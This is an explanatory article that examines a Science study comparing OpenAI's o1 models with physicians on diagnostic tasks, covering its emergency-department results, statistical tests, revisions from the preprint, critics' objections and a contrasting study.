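The o1 model did better than both doctors at every touchpoint. With only the triage data, it found more diagnoses than either doctor did at the second touchpoint, when the doctors had the emergency physician's notes, laboratory results and imaging reports.

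According to the preprint, o1 did at least as well as GPT-4o at each touchpoint, and both models consistently outperformed the doctors. GPT-4o has no built-in reasoning step, which suggests that this step accounts for only part of o1's lead over the doctors.

eWeek and other outlets report that o1's advantage was largest at triage, as the preprint also did. In the published figures that depends on the doctor. Against Physician 1, o1's lead was nine patients at triage, eight at the second touchpoint and two at admission. Against Physician 2 it was 13, then 15, then nine. The data show more clearly that the lead shrank at admission than that it was greatest at triage.

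The doctors caught up because they gained more from the admission notes. Between the second and third touchpoints, each doctor's total rose by 13 patients and o1's by seven. o1 may need less information to suggest the right disease. The admission note may also have often contained the answer, as it did for the invented patient, which would bring everyone's scores closer together. Both explanations are probably partly true, and o1 also had fewer cases left to gain.

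The emergency physician's work added surprisingly little, even though test results first appear at this touchpoint. It raised o1's total by four patients, Physician 1's by five and Physician 2's by two. A likely reason is that a high score requires a fairly specific diagnosis, and for many patients the first round of tests rules out some conditions without identifying what is wrong.

Michigan Public describes one of the real cases, a patient with a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that has traveled to the lungs) who improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working. The AI instead correctly connected the decline with the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. That history was already in the record, and a second reader could help a busy team by pointing out such details. In this experiment, though, the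 team never received the AI's suggestion.

At triage, o1 did not name the diagnosis or anything very close to it for 25 of the 76 patients, and at admission it still missed 14. Xing, the Sheffield researcher who commented on the management cases, told the Science Media Centre that the paper does not analyze where or for whom the model fails. Its mistakes could be spread evenly or concentrated among elderly patients or people with unusual symptoms.

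### Which differences were statistically significant?

*“Thinking” AI Outperforms Human Doctors on Real-Life Data* reports that o1's lead was no longer statistically significant by the time patients were admitted. You Can Know Things similarly says o1 was slightly more likely than the doctors to include the diagnosis at the first two stages, with no difference at the third.

Whether o1's nine-patient lead over Physician 1 is significant depends on whether the analysis accounts for the fact that both assessed the same patients. A test that treats the results as coming from two separate groups of 76 patients compares 51 successes with 42 and gives a p-value of about 0.13, well short of significance. By the same test, o1's leads over Physician 2 at the first two touchpoints are significant, with p-values of about 0.03 and 0.01.

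But the patients were the same, so McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one contestant succeeded and the other failed, suits the data better. Suppose that at triage o1 alone was right about 12 patients and Physician 1 alone about three. The difference is nine, as in the actual results, and the test without the continuity correction gives

χ² = (12 − 3)² / (12 + 3) = 81 / 15 = 5.4,

which corresponds to p = 0.02. If the split was 20 to 11, the difference is still nine, but p rises to about 0.11. By this test, o1's lead over Physician 1 at triage is significant only if the two disagreed on no more than 21 patients.

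McNemar's test handles one pair of contestants at a time. The *Science* paper used a mixed-effects logistic model, which can analyze all of them together. It is a relative of the linear model the group used for the management and landmark cases, adapted to an outcome that is either a success or a failure. If p is the probability that a list succeeds, a simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = effect of the contestant + effect of the touchpoint + effect of the patient.

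The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The patient term accounts for repeated cases by raising or lowering everyone's odds by the same factor, depending on how easy that patient was to diagnose.

An obvious illness might triple the odds of a correct diagnosis. A doctor with a 50% chance on a typical patient has odds of 1 to 1, which would become 3 to 1, or 75%. A model with a 67% chance has odds of about 2 to 1, which would become 6 to 1, or 86%. If a harder case cut the odds to a third of their typical value, the chances would fall to 25% for the doctor and 40% for the model. The model's odds are about twice the doctor's in each case, and the analysis estimates this ratio after allowing for differences between patients.

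Without the patient term, the analysis would treat the 12 lists for each patient (four contestants at three touchpoints) as if they came from 12 unrelated patients, making 912 patients in all. It would also lose the advantage of having every contestant diagnose the same people.

At admission, o1 and Physician 1 differed by only two patients, a gap too small to mean much under any method. The two doctors differed by seven.

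## What changed between the first preprint and the Science paper?

The *Science* paper is the fourth public version of this study. Brodeur and colleagues posted the first preprint on 14 December 2024, revised it on 19 May and 2 June 2025, and published the final paper on 30 April 2026. The biggest addition, the emergency department study, came in the May 2025 revision. Before publication, the group dropped three emergency patients, added statistical tests, collected more answers on the management cases and compared o1-preview with doctors on the published conferences. It also stopped calling the results superhuman. None of the changes to the data reversed a finding, but the group strengthened its claims and later partly softened them.

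| | Version 1 | Version 2 | *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 14 December 2024 | 19 May 2025 | 30 April 2026 |
| Authors | 18 | 25 | 25 |
| Use of "superhuman" | In the title and for some results | In the title and for every experiment | None |
| Emergency patients | None | 79 | 76 |
| o1's successes at triage | – | 52 (65.8%) | 51 (67.1%) |
| Significance tests for the emergency study | – | No | Yes |
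| o1-preview's answers to each Grey Matters case | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| o1-preview's median Grey Matters score | 86% | 86% | 89% |
| Doctors to compare with on the published conferences | No | No | Yes, for 101 cases |
| Residents' responses on the teaching cases | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Wordiness listed as a limitation | Yes | No | No |
| Public analysis code | No | No | Yes |

The team posted version 3 of the preprint on the day *Science* received the manuscript. That was only two weeks after version 2, so version 2 is probably close to what the journal's editors first read.

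### What the second version added

Seven authors joined when the study added emergency patients: Liam McCoy, Haadi Mombini, Christopher Lucas, Misha Fotoohi, Matthew Gwiazdon, Daniele Restifo and Daniel Restrepo. All but Restrepo list Beth Israel or its parent health system as an employer. This is consistent with the study's need for people with access to the hospital's records, but the paper's contribution statement doesn't specify what each of them did.

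The group also rewrote the introduction. In the abstract of version 1, Brodeur and colleagues began with the weaknesses of multiple-choice exams and ended by asking for better benchmarks and trials in real clinical settings. Version 2 instead began with Ledley and Lusted, whose 1959 paper had proposed testing computers on difficult cases. This presented the study as a response to their challenge rather than a search for a harder exam. The abstract in *Science* concluded that LLMs "have eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning" and called only for trials. The choice of journal may have influenced the new opening, since Ledley and Lusted had published in *Science* and the group submitted its own paper there two weeks after posting the new introduction.

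Version 1 listed o1-preview's wordiness among the limitations, but version 2 and the *Science* paper omit this warning. It should have stayed, because the group never added a test of how much of the model's large lead on the Grey Matters cases comes from the length of its answers. The blogger allenlimd made this the first objection in a response submitted to *Science*.

### Three fewer emergency patients

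The *Science* paper covers 76 of the 79 emergency patients in version 2, and its main text gives no reason for the difference.

The table shows how many patients each contestant diagnosed exactly or very closely, first in version 2 (out of 79) and then in *Science* (out of 76).

| Contestant | Triage | Emergency physician's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 52 (65.8%), then 51 | 55 (69.6%), then 55 | 63 (79.7%), then 62 |
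| Physician 1 | 43 (54.4%), then 42 | 48 (60.8%), then 47 | 60 (75.9%), then 60 |
| Physician 2 | 38 (48.1%), then 38 | 40 (50.6%), then 40 | 54 (68.4%), then 53 |

If the remaining patients kept their scores, the three who left the study were hard to diagnose. The two doctors and o1 each tried to diagnose all three at three touchpoints, and five of the 27 attempts succeeded. Without these patients, every percentage therefore rose or stayed the same, but o1's lead over each doctor changed by at most one patient at any touchpoint. At triage, its lead over Physician 1 stayed at nine patients.

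Version 2 had scored three blank lists as 0, and the team may have later excluded patients with blank lists instead. The totals only partly support this explanation. Removing three patients should remove 36 lists, one per patient from each of the four contestants at each of the three touchpoints, but the number of lists the raters scored fell by 34, from 945 to 911. Two of the blank lists therefore probably belonged to patients who were removed. The remaining 76 patients should have 912 scored lists, which suggests that one blank remained. Missing answers can't be the whole reason for the removals, then, unless the team excluded patients with blank lists inconsistently.

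### Testing the emergency results

In version 2, Brodeur and colleagues compared the contestants' success rates without testing whether chance could explain the differences. For *Science*, they fitted a mixed-effects logistic model and found significant differences at the first two touchpoints but none at admission. They don't specify in the main text which pairs of contestants differed. The legend of the emergency chart includes only one star, for p-values of 0.05 or less, whereas the chart of management scores uses a scale of up to four, so it seems that none of the emergency differences met a stricter threshold.

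The final paper also reports that the two raters gave the same Bond score to 496 of 911 lists (54%), with a kappa of 0.51. Agreement was higher for the published conferences, at 66% for GPT-4's lists in 2023 and 84% for o1-preview's. The 911 lists could be harder to score because a patient admitted with several problems at once may not have a single clear diagnosis to compare a list with.

The kappa makes the agreement look slightly better than it was. The Bond scale has five possible scores, so two raters who use them in the same proportions will match at least 20% of the time by chance. With 54% agreement, an ordinary kappa could then be no higher than

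(0.54 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.43.

The reported 0.51 is therefore almost certainly a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are close. The group also used a weighted kappa for the landmark cases. Weighting is sensible here because a disagreement between 4 and 5 doesn't affect the result. The main text doesn't report how many disagreements were between 3 and 4, which determine whether a list counts as a success.

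The *Science* paper also reports that the second rater in the blinding check chose "can't tell" for 94.4% of lists, so the odd figure of 84.6% in version 2 was probably a misprint for 94.6%. The first rater's figures barely changed.

### More answers on the management cases

For the preprint, o1-preview answered each of the five Grey Matters cases once. For the *Science* paper, it answered each case three times, and its median score rose from 86% to 89%. The range covering the middle half of its scores widened from 82–87% to 79–91%, so the model was less consistent than it had appeared from the first five answers.

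Its estimated lead over doctors with conventional resources stayed almost the same, at 48.4 points instead of 49.0. The 95% confidence interval narrowed a great deal, from 31.7–66.3 to 38.3–58.5. That is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. If most of the uncertainty comes from having so few answers from o1-preview, then collecting three times as many should divide the margin of error by the square root of three:

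17.3 / √3 = 10.0

The new margin of error is 10.1 points. In the comparison with GPT-4 alone, the margin shrank less, from about 19 points to 12, presumably because GPT-4's answers also add uncertainty and the group had no new ones.

The extra answers make o1-preview's average on these five cases more certain. They are weak evidence of how it would do on a new case, because they come from the same model reading the same five cases.

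The group did not do the same for the six landmark cases, where it would have helped more. For those cases, o1-preview still has only one answer each, and its lead over doctors is still just short of statistical significance.

### Doctors for the published conferences

Before the *Science* paper, the group had compared o1-preview's performance on the clinicopathological conferences only with that of other software. The final version adds doctors' results on 101 of the 143 cases, taken from *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, a study by Google researchers led by Daniel McDuff. These doctors are therefore historical controls, like those in the other written-case experiments. Brodeur and colleagues report that o1-preview did better than the doctors on its first diagnosis and on its first ten, and give the numbers in the supplement.

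According to allenlimd, who quotes the supplement, o1-preview's first diagnosis was right in 66.3% of the 101 cases, and one of its first ten was right in 81.2%. The 66.3% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Across all 143 conferences, o1-preview ranked the correct disease first in 52%, or about 74 cases. If it did so in 67 of the 101, it did so in only seven or eight of the other 42, a rate below 20%. Yet it listed the correct disease somewhere in about 30 of those 42 (71%), not far below its rate on the 101.

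It's hard to see why the model would keep finding the right disease in the remaining cases but almost stop ranking it first. More likely, the new comparison used a different set of o1-preview's answers or a looser rule for what counts as correct. The model may well have beaten the doctors under either rule, but the 66.3% and the 52% shouldn't be read as results of the same test.

### Smaller corrections

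The Science paper corrects the residents' total on the NEJM Healer cases from 80 responses to 72. Their 16 perfect scores are therefore 22% of responses, not 20%, which doesn't affect the comparison with o1-preview.

The group also corrected the number of management cases that doctors had completed, from 176 with GPT-4 and 199 without it to 178 and 197. The total is still 375. For the landmark cases, version 2 gave the number of doctors in each group, 25, as the number of responses. The *Science* paper gives the number of completed cases, 125 and 119.

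The Science paper introduces a discrepancy in the number of cases graded. The two graders scored o1-preview's choice of next test in 136 conferences, but the paper reports their agreement as 113 out of 130, and the main text doesn't explain why the other six are missing. The kappa for their agreement is 0.26, close to the preprint's 0.28.

Buckley deposited the analysis code and scoring rubrics in Zenodo, a public archive, in 2026. Other researchers can get the published and teaching cases through the journal's owner, and can ask Rodman for the landmark and Grey Matters cases. The probability questions were already public. The emergency records must stay private, so outsiders can inspect the method used in the experiment with real patients but can't regrade the diagnosis lists.

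### The rise and fall of "superhuman"

The title of all three preprint versions began with "superhuman". Version 1 applied the term fairly selectively, though, and its abstract reported that o1-preview had not improved at estimating probabilities or at the triage differential (the cannot-miss diagnoses).

In version 2, Brodeur and colleagues claimed superhuman ability in every experiment. The emergency study added evidence for a strong claim, but it did not change the results of the other experiments. Neither the triage comparison on the teaching cases nor the lead on the landmark cases was significant. The experiment on the published conferences did not include doctors for comparison, so nobody could say whether o1-preview was better than a human on those cases.

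"Superhuman" also suggests a level that no person reaches. The studies mostly compared o1-preview with the average or median of a group, and some doctors did as well as the model on individual cases. Attending physicians wrote 28 notes that earned a perfect R-IDEA score. The emergency study had only two doctors, and one of them diagnosed just two fewer patients correctly than o1 at admission.

The word no longer appears in the *Science* paper, and the title now begins with "Performance". The text is also more cautious. Brodeur and colleagues stress that they tested doctors and models only on text. They call the emergency study a "proof of concept" and point out that emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately than about naming the disease.

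They also acknowledge that o1 did not always improve clearly on earlier models, and give the cannot-miss diagnoses and the landmark cases as examples. Nearly the same admission was in the abstract of version 1, but it has moved to the last of five limitations, and the landmark cases have replaced probability estimates as an example. They now describe o1-preview's probability estimates as similar to GPT-4's but modestly better overall, which is a fair description of the estimation errors in the preprint.

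Not all of the wording became more careful. The discussion refers to a comparison with "hundreds of expert physicians", but most of these people were respondents to the probability survey, who included many residents and some nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

### Did the model outperform doctors in all experiments?

The strongest claim left in the abstract is "In all experiments, the LLM outperformed physician baselines". The experiments support it to different degrees.

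| Test | Comparison with doctors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Published conferences | o1-preview ahead on 101 cases | No p-value in the main text |
| Teaching cases, written reasoning | 78 of 80 scores perfect, against 28 of 80 for attendings and 16 of 72 for residents | Yes |
| Teaching cases, cannot-miss diagnoses | Median of 92% included, against 50% for attendings and 67% for residents | No |
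| Grey Matters cases | 48.4 points above doctors with conventional resources | Yes |
| Landmark cases | 20.2 points above doctors with conventional resources | No (p = 0.055) |
| Probability estimates | Smaller average error on 11 of 12 estimates | No test reported |
| Emergency cases, first two touchpoints | o1 ahead of both doctors | Yes, for at least some comparisons |
| Emergency cases, admission | o1 ahead by two and nine patients | No |

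The sentence is nearly right about who scored higher. The model did better in every row. Within those rows, the clinicians had a smaller average error only on the probability of a urinary tract infection after a positive culture.

The sentence in the abstract is wrong if "outperformed" means that the study showed a real difference. In the results, the team writes that o1-preview "performed comparably" to doctors on the landmark cases, whether or not the doctors used GPT-4, so the same 20-point lead can't count as better performance in the abstract. "Scored higher, though not always significantly" would have been consistent with both sections.

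The change in how the group counted its experiments also helps the claim. Version 1 listed the triage differential as one of five experiments in its abstract, so a nonsignificant result there meant that one of the five had failed. The *Science* paper counts by set of cases, so the same test, of cannot-miss diagnoses, becomes one part of the teaching-case experiment, alongside the highly significant result for written reasoning. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the second makes the weaker result easier to overlook.

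The same sentence in the abstract also says the LLM showed continued improvement over earlier generations of AI in all experiments, which doesn't fit the limitation about the cannot-miss diagnoses and landmark cases.

Adding doctors for the conferences fixed one defect. Without them, a statement that the model outperformed doctors in "all experiments" would have included an experiment that had no doctors for comparison.

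### What the dates suggest about peer review

*Science* received the manuscript on 2 June 2025 and accepted it on 23 February 2026. The emergency study, the new authors, the passage about Ledley and Lusted, and the removal of the warning about wordiness were all public by 19 May 2025, so these changes can't have been responses to the journal's reviewers.

The group kept working on the paper after submitting it. allenlimd reports from the supplement that the model runs continued until August 2025. The extra management answers or the new comparison on the conferences may date from then. In the discussion, Brodeur and colleagues write that models handle images and sound less well than text, and that they expect newer models to do at least as well as o1. Both statements cite a paper that Buckley and others posted in September 2025, so the group must have finished them while the journal was considering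 the submission.

"Superhuman" was still in the title of the third version, posted on the day of submission, so it was most likely dropped during the same period. Many of the other late changes are ones a reviewer might well request: significance tests, a measure of agreement between raters, more than one answer per case, and a human comparison where there was none. But peer review may not account for all of them.

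The dates can't establish that. Authors can find their own mistakes, editors can ask for a different title, and the group had more than a year of public comment on the preprint to draw on. The supplementary files listed with the paper don't include the reviewers' reports or the authors' replies, which would show who asked for each change. Some journals publish these documents. Nature (2025) announced in *Transparent peer review to be extended to all of Nature's research papers* that it would do so automatically for research papers submitted from 16 June 2025, two weeks after the group submitted its paper to *Science*. Before then, *Nature* had let authors choose.

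## How far can the comparison with doctors be trusted?

The comparison is most trustworthy for the emergency cases, where o1 and the doctors assessed the same patients and raters scored their lists of possible diagnoses without knowing which came from o1. But that part of the study covered only two internists and 76 patients at one hospital. The model's lead was larger on some of the written cases, but the doctors' scores there came from earlier studies, so part of the lead could be due to different graders or to what earns points on the scales. The objections to the study mostly make the size of the model's lead uncertain and give little reason to think the doctors were better at these tests.

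### Doctors' scores from earlier studies

allenlimd gives three ways in which old scores can mislead: circumstances may have changed since the doctors answered, new graders may be stricter or more lenient than the old ones, and the original study may have recruited unusual doctors. The blogger also writes that the doctors had different cases from the model, which is wrong. The group reused the old cases precisely so that the model would face the same ones.

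The change of graders matters most. In the two randomized trials, graders scored answers from doctors and from GPT-4 without knowing which was which. For the same cases, Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians from their own team grade answers that all came from o1-preview, so the source could not be hidden from them.

A change in grading strictness can't plausibly explain the result on the Grey Matters cases. A lead of 48 points out of 100 is about 11 points on the 23-point rubric for atrial fibrillation, and two doctors applying the same checklist will rarely differ by that much. Strictness could more plausibly explain the result on the landmark cases. The graders in the original trial conferred only if their scores differed by more than 10%, so they accepted differences of up to half of o1-preview's 20-point lead.

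The comparison on the teaching cases is also vulnerable to differences between graders, because the team compared how often the AI and the doctors earned a perfect 10 on the R-IDEA scale. The attending physicians' median score was 9, so a grader one point more generous would have given many of their notes a 10. The two new graders agreed with each other on 79 of 80 responses, but that doesn't show they would have agreed with the graders of the 2024 study. The team could have tested this by mixing some of the doctors' old answers with o1-preview's and having the new graders score them all.

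The model and the doctors also worked under different conditions. According to allenlimd, the researchers set the model's reasoning effort to high and allowed up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) of output. The doctors in the trials had one hour for up to five or six cases. A hospital choosing a tool would want the comparison to include this difference between software and people, but it means the scores don't show how well the doctors could have reasoned with more time.

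### Do the scales favor long answers?

allenlimd's main objection is that the scales reward listing things. One Grey Matters question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points spread over 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, and so does asking whether the patient can afford enough food. A doctor who orders the three most useful tests will score badly even if those are the right three. (A question about antibiotics is an exception, because it lists clinically wrong choices that earn nothing.)

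Comparing the experiments, the blogger allenlimd argues that the type of scoring scale explains much of the model's advantage. The model's lead was largest on the Grey Matters cases, where the checklist rewards long answers most. It was not significant on the landmark cases or the cannot-miss diagnoses, which the blogger regards as tests of focused judgement.

The pattern is real, but it has other explanations. Doctors with conventional resources scored 34% on the Grey Matters cases and 74% on the landmark cases, so no model could have led them by more than 26 points on the landmark cases. Most of the points in the landmark rubric are for written arguments, so it is an odd example of a scale that rewards focus. Listing more diseases also helps with including the cannot-miss ones. o1-preview had a large lead over the attendings on that measure, but there were too few cases for the lead to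 be statistically significant.

The emergency study best answers this objection. The doctors and o1 could each list no more than five diagnoses, and o1 still did better at triage. allenlimd accepts that this experiment is well designed but wrongly writes that o1 put the right diagnosis at the top of its list for 67.1% of patients. That figure is the share of patients for whom the right diagnosis, or something very close, was anywhere among the five.

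The objection is still a good reason not to quote "89% versus 34%" as a measure of how much better o1-preview manages patients. In a statement quoted in Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, Brodeur gave a related warning that the models tend to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good. On a scale without penalties, suggesting such tests does not lower the score.

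### Could o1-preview have seen the answers?

The *New England Journal of Medicine* conferences all come with published answers, and most appeared before o1-preview's training data ended in October 2023. If the model had memorized some of them, it should have done worse on those published after that date. Brodeur and colleagues found that it listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the cases from before the cutoff and 73.5% of those from after, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

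The percentages fit 87 correct out of 109 earlier cases and 25 out of 34 later ones. A standard chi-squared test on those counts gives the reported p-value, so the reconstruction is probably right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

6.3 ± 1.96 × √(79.8 × 20.2 / 109 + 73.5 × 26.5 / 34) = 6.3 ± 16.6 percentage points,

or from about −10 to +23. The model may have done somewhat better on the new cases, or memorization may have raised its score on the old ones by more than 20 points. With only 34 later cases, the test would have found a significant drop only if o1-preview had got 20 or fewer of them right, a success rate of 59% at most.

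Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that the check makes contamination unlikely but can't completely rule it out. "Unlikely" is a little strong for a check this small. But the later conferences give a cleaner estimate of the model's ability, and 73.5% is still a good result on cases this difficult.

Other experiments give better evidence on whether o1-preview had memorized the answers. Nobody has published the landmark cases, and the emergency records are private. Morgan and colleagues published the probability questions and reference answers in 2021, but o1-preview probably had not memorized them, since it put the chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive culture at 90%, when the published answer was at most 8.3%.

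### Two doctors set the answers and scored the lists

Kanjee and Rodman decided what each emergency patient really had, then scored every list of diagnoses against their own conclusions. Both are authors, and Rodman helped conceive and supervise the study. Before discussing their disagreements, they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51.

Imprecise scoring is more likely to have hidden part of o1's lead than to have created it, as long as the errors were unrelated to who wrote the list. Suppose the raters put 10% of the successful lists in the failing group and 10% of the failing lists in the successful group. A true success rate of p would then appear as

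0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.8p + 0.1,

so a real gap of 15 points between two contestants would shrink to 12.

Errors in the answer key would affect o1 and the doctors about equally, because both had to match the same diagnosis. But the errors would not be random if the hospital team settled on a wrong diagnosis that nobody later corrected. The raters could have adopted that diagnosis from the record, and a list that repeated it, whether from o1 or a doctor, would then have scored better than one that correctly disagreed. This could matter most at admission, when the input included the team's own assessment.

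Blinding protected against open favoritism, and the raters could seldom tell who had written a list. Having a separate panel set the diagnoses would have been better still. It would have taken more physician time, but readers would not have had to trust the same two people to both set the diagnoses and rate the lists.

### What 76 admitted patients can show

At triage, o1 was successful for 51 of 76 patients, or 67.1%. The standard error of that percentage is

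√(0.671 × 0.329 / 76) = 0.054,

and 1.96 times this gives a margin of 10.6 points either way. The exact binomial method, which the group used for the published conferences, gives a similar 95% interval of about 55% to 77%. If the team had drawn another 76 patients from the same population, a result of 60% or 74% would not have been surprising.

The number of doctors limits the comparison more than the number of patients does. At triage, one doctor scored 55.3% and the other 50.0%. Treating them as a random sample of internists gives an average of 52.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 86%. The interval is that wide because two people provide almost no information about how much doctors vary. Internists probably vary less than this interval suggests, but the experiment can show only that o1 did better than these two, and a third doctor might have beaten it.

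The sample also includes only patients whom the hospital admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care. All of them were ill enough to stay, which nobody could have known at triage. Suppose 100 people arrive with chest pain, ten of them are having a heart attack, and the doctors admit those ten and ten others. Heart attack is then the right diagnosis for half of the admitted patients but only a tenth of the arrivals. A doctor or model that suspected a heart attack in everyone would do well in this study, but would cause a lot of needless worry and testing at triage.

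Leaving out the patients who went home removes a large part of the problem, which is recognizing who is not seriously ill. Leaving them out was practical because an admitted patient has a longer record from which to establish the true diagnosis, while someone sent home with stomach pain may never get a definite diagnosis. The omission probably helped both o1 and the doctors. It is unknown whether it helped o1 more, and 67% shouldn't be read as o1's success rate for everyone who comes to the emergency department.

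The team acknowledges in *Science* that results may vary with the diagnosis, the patient and the place. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London was blunter, telling the Science Media Centre that success on case vignettes from Boston "tells you little" about a 78-year-old with a head injury in London. His criticism overlooks the study's real patients, but they were all in Boston too, and the sample excluded surgical admissions.

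### Internists instead of emergency physicians

The two doctors were specialists in internal medicine. Kristen Panthagani, the emergency medicine trainee who writes You Can Know Things, argues that this makes the result hard to interpret, because emergency physicians have far more practice diagnosing with very little information. She points out that the internists trailed o1 at the two stages that emergency doctors normally lead, and matched it at admission, which is internists' usual work.

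That fits her argument but isn't strong evidence for it. A diagnosis in the admission notes would help anyone catch up, and one of the two doctors was still nine patients behind o1.

Her other, more fundamental objection is that an emergency physician's main aim on first seeing a patient is to find out whether something could kill them, and guessing the final diagnosis comes second. With only five places on the list, such a doctor will include a heart attack before heartburn even if heartburn is more likely. The Bond score would mark that list as a failure if the patient had heartburn.

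Emergency physicians might have scored higher than the internists because of their experience, or lower because they would have used some of the five places for dangerous but unlikely diseases. Including them would have been fairer, but the scoring would have had to change too.

Panthagani suggests measuring how often the AI misses a deadly diagnosis. In the emergency study, a missed blood clot in the lungs counts the same as a missed case of gout. The raters had already established what each patient had, so the team could have counted how often the AI and the doctors listed the life-threatening conditions. The paper reports such a measure only for the teaching cases, where o1-preview's lead was not significant.

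The doctors also had to work from the same notes as o1, which was fair in one sense but took away things they normally rely on, such as the sound of a patient's breathing and the chance to ask another question. Harvard Magazine quotes Manrai making a similar point about X-rays and heart tracings. The comparison is reasonable for a written second opinion, because a colleague giving one also depends on the record, but it can't show who would do better with the patient in the room.

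### Mistakes the study did not analyze

Wei Xing of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that o1's average accuracy offers "limited reassurance" because the paper doesn't show for whom the model fails.

The study's 76 patients are too few to break the results down by type of patient. If 15 of them were over 80 and o1 succeeded with ten, its true success rate for that group could be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. A description of the 25 patients it missed at triage would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether o1 overlooked emergencies or was merely vague about minor illnesses.

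The 2024 study counted instances of incorrect reasoning by GPT-4. The *Science* paper by Brodeur and colleagues, like the preprint, gives no such count for o1-preview's answers to the teaching cases, and there is none in the supplement's tables or figures.

This gap is probably the easiest to fill, since the answers already exist and two physicians could check them in the same way. It matters because a doctor reading a second opinion sees the argument as well as the list. Faisal said that LLMs still confidently invent things, that fluent writing makes a wrong answer more dangerous, and that the paper does not address these risks or the risk of over-relying on the model.

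### Why did another study find that models do badly?

Seventeen days before the *Science* paper appeared, another Harvard-affiliated team, at Mass General Brigham, published results that seem to contradict it. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including o1, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models often failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet be trusted without supervision.

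On these select-all-that-apply questions, a model "failed" if it missed any correct option or chose any incorrect one. In the emergency study, by contrast, o1 needed only one good diagnosis among five.

| | Emergency cases (Brodeur and colleagues) | MSD Manual cases (Rao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Hospital records of 76 real patients | 29 published teaching cases |
| Task | List up to five possible diagnoses | Identify every condition that belongs in the differential |
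| Success | The final diagnosis, or something very close, is on the list | All correct options and no incorrect ones |
| Graders | Two attending physicians, without knowing the source | One medical student for each answer |
| Comparison with doctors | Two internists | None |

All-or-nothing scoring makes a fairly good performance look very poor. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

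The models' average accuracy, apparently scored with partial credit, supports this explanation. It ranged from 81% to 90% across all question types, and was only about 8 percentage points lower on questions about the differential diagnosis than on those about which tests to order.

Rao and colleagues attribute the failures to LLMs settling too early on a single answer, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their scores can't establish this, because a model fails a question if it leaves out a correct disease or if it makes the opposite mistake and adds one the manual excludes. They also had no doctors' answers, and they state that the study was not designed for comparisons with humans. Doctors might fail most of these questions too under the same rule.

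The researchers also left the optional reasoning setting off in models that had one. This probably made little difference to o1, whose reasoning step is built in, but it means the results underestimate what some of the other models can do.

On one point the two studies agree: reasoning models did better. Rao and colleagues combined each model's accuracy in five areas (differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis, management and other questions) by plotting the five values on a radar chart and measuring the area inside. If the accuracies are a₁ to a₅ in order around the chart, the area as a share of the maximum is

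(a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5.

Models designed for reasoning averaged 0.76 and the others 0.67. The formula makes differences in accuracy look larger because it multiplies accuracies together. A model with 87% accuracy in every area would score 0.76, and one with 82% would score 0.67.

Both studies also found that models do better as they get more information. Arya Rao, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, said that models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". The emergency results suggest that doctors struggle there too, since o1 clearly outperformed both of them at triage. The article also says that all the models failed to produce an "appropriate" differential more than 80% of the time, but a differential could be appropriate despite one arguable omission. The study by Rao and colleagues is good evidence that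 models seldom reproduce an expert's complete list, but it provides little evidence about whether they are worse than doctors at including the disease the patient turns out to have.

### Reactions from other experts

*Science* published a commentary in the same issue, *AI can reason like a physician—what comes next?*, by Ashley Hopkins and Erik Cornelisse of Flinders University in Australia. They accept the main finding but don't think it is enough to justify putting AI to use. They write, in a passage quoted by allenlimd, that "passing examinations is not the same as being a doctor". Cornelisse did tell The Medical Republic, for its article *AI probably not ready for wider deployment in healthcare*, that AI can now reason through messy emergency cases "as well as experienced doctors".

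They are particularly worried that people will use a system for something nobody has tested it on. Their example is ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. OpenAI did not design it for triage, but according to Aged Care Insite, it underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies in an independent evaluation of triage tasks. This was a different product doing a different task, so it doesn't count against o1's results, but it shows why a good score on written second opinions doesn't establish that a chatbot is reliable for a patient who consults it at home.

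Cornelisse asked for four things:

- tests in supervised settings that resemble real care and include images and sound
- comparisons of AI alone, clinicians alone, and clinicians with AI
- a clear definition of what each system is for, with human results to judge it against
- evidence that patients do better

The group's two GPT-4 trials had already made the second kind of comparison, though with written cases and an older model. In Flinders University's *Medical AI moving faster than safety checks* (2026), Cornelisse also argues that AI should be held to standards comparable to those for doctors, who do not practise without supervision and evaluation.

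Independent experts praised the research. Carneiro called the paper excellent and thought it was the first to show convincingly that LLMs can rival clinicians on some real-world reasoning tasks. He added that benchmarks can measure reasoning quality but not a system's safety. Faisal described the evaluation methods as "exemplary", citing the blinding, the established scoring scales and the many doctors used for comparison. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science at Edinburgh, said the systems were starting to look like useful tools for second opinions, especially when a doctor needs to consider a wider range of diagnoses.

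David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told NPR that the technology was "quite accurate, possibly ready for prime time", and that the open question was how to introduce it in ways that improve care. Joseph Alderman, an anesthetist and AI researcher at Birmingham, said that making diagnoses and treatment plans from written information is only a small part of most doctors' work, which also includes comforting patients and their families.

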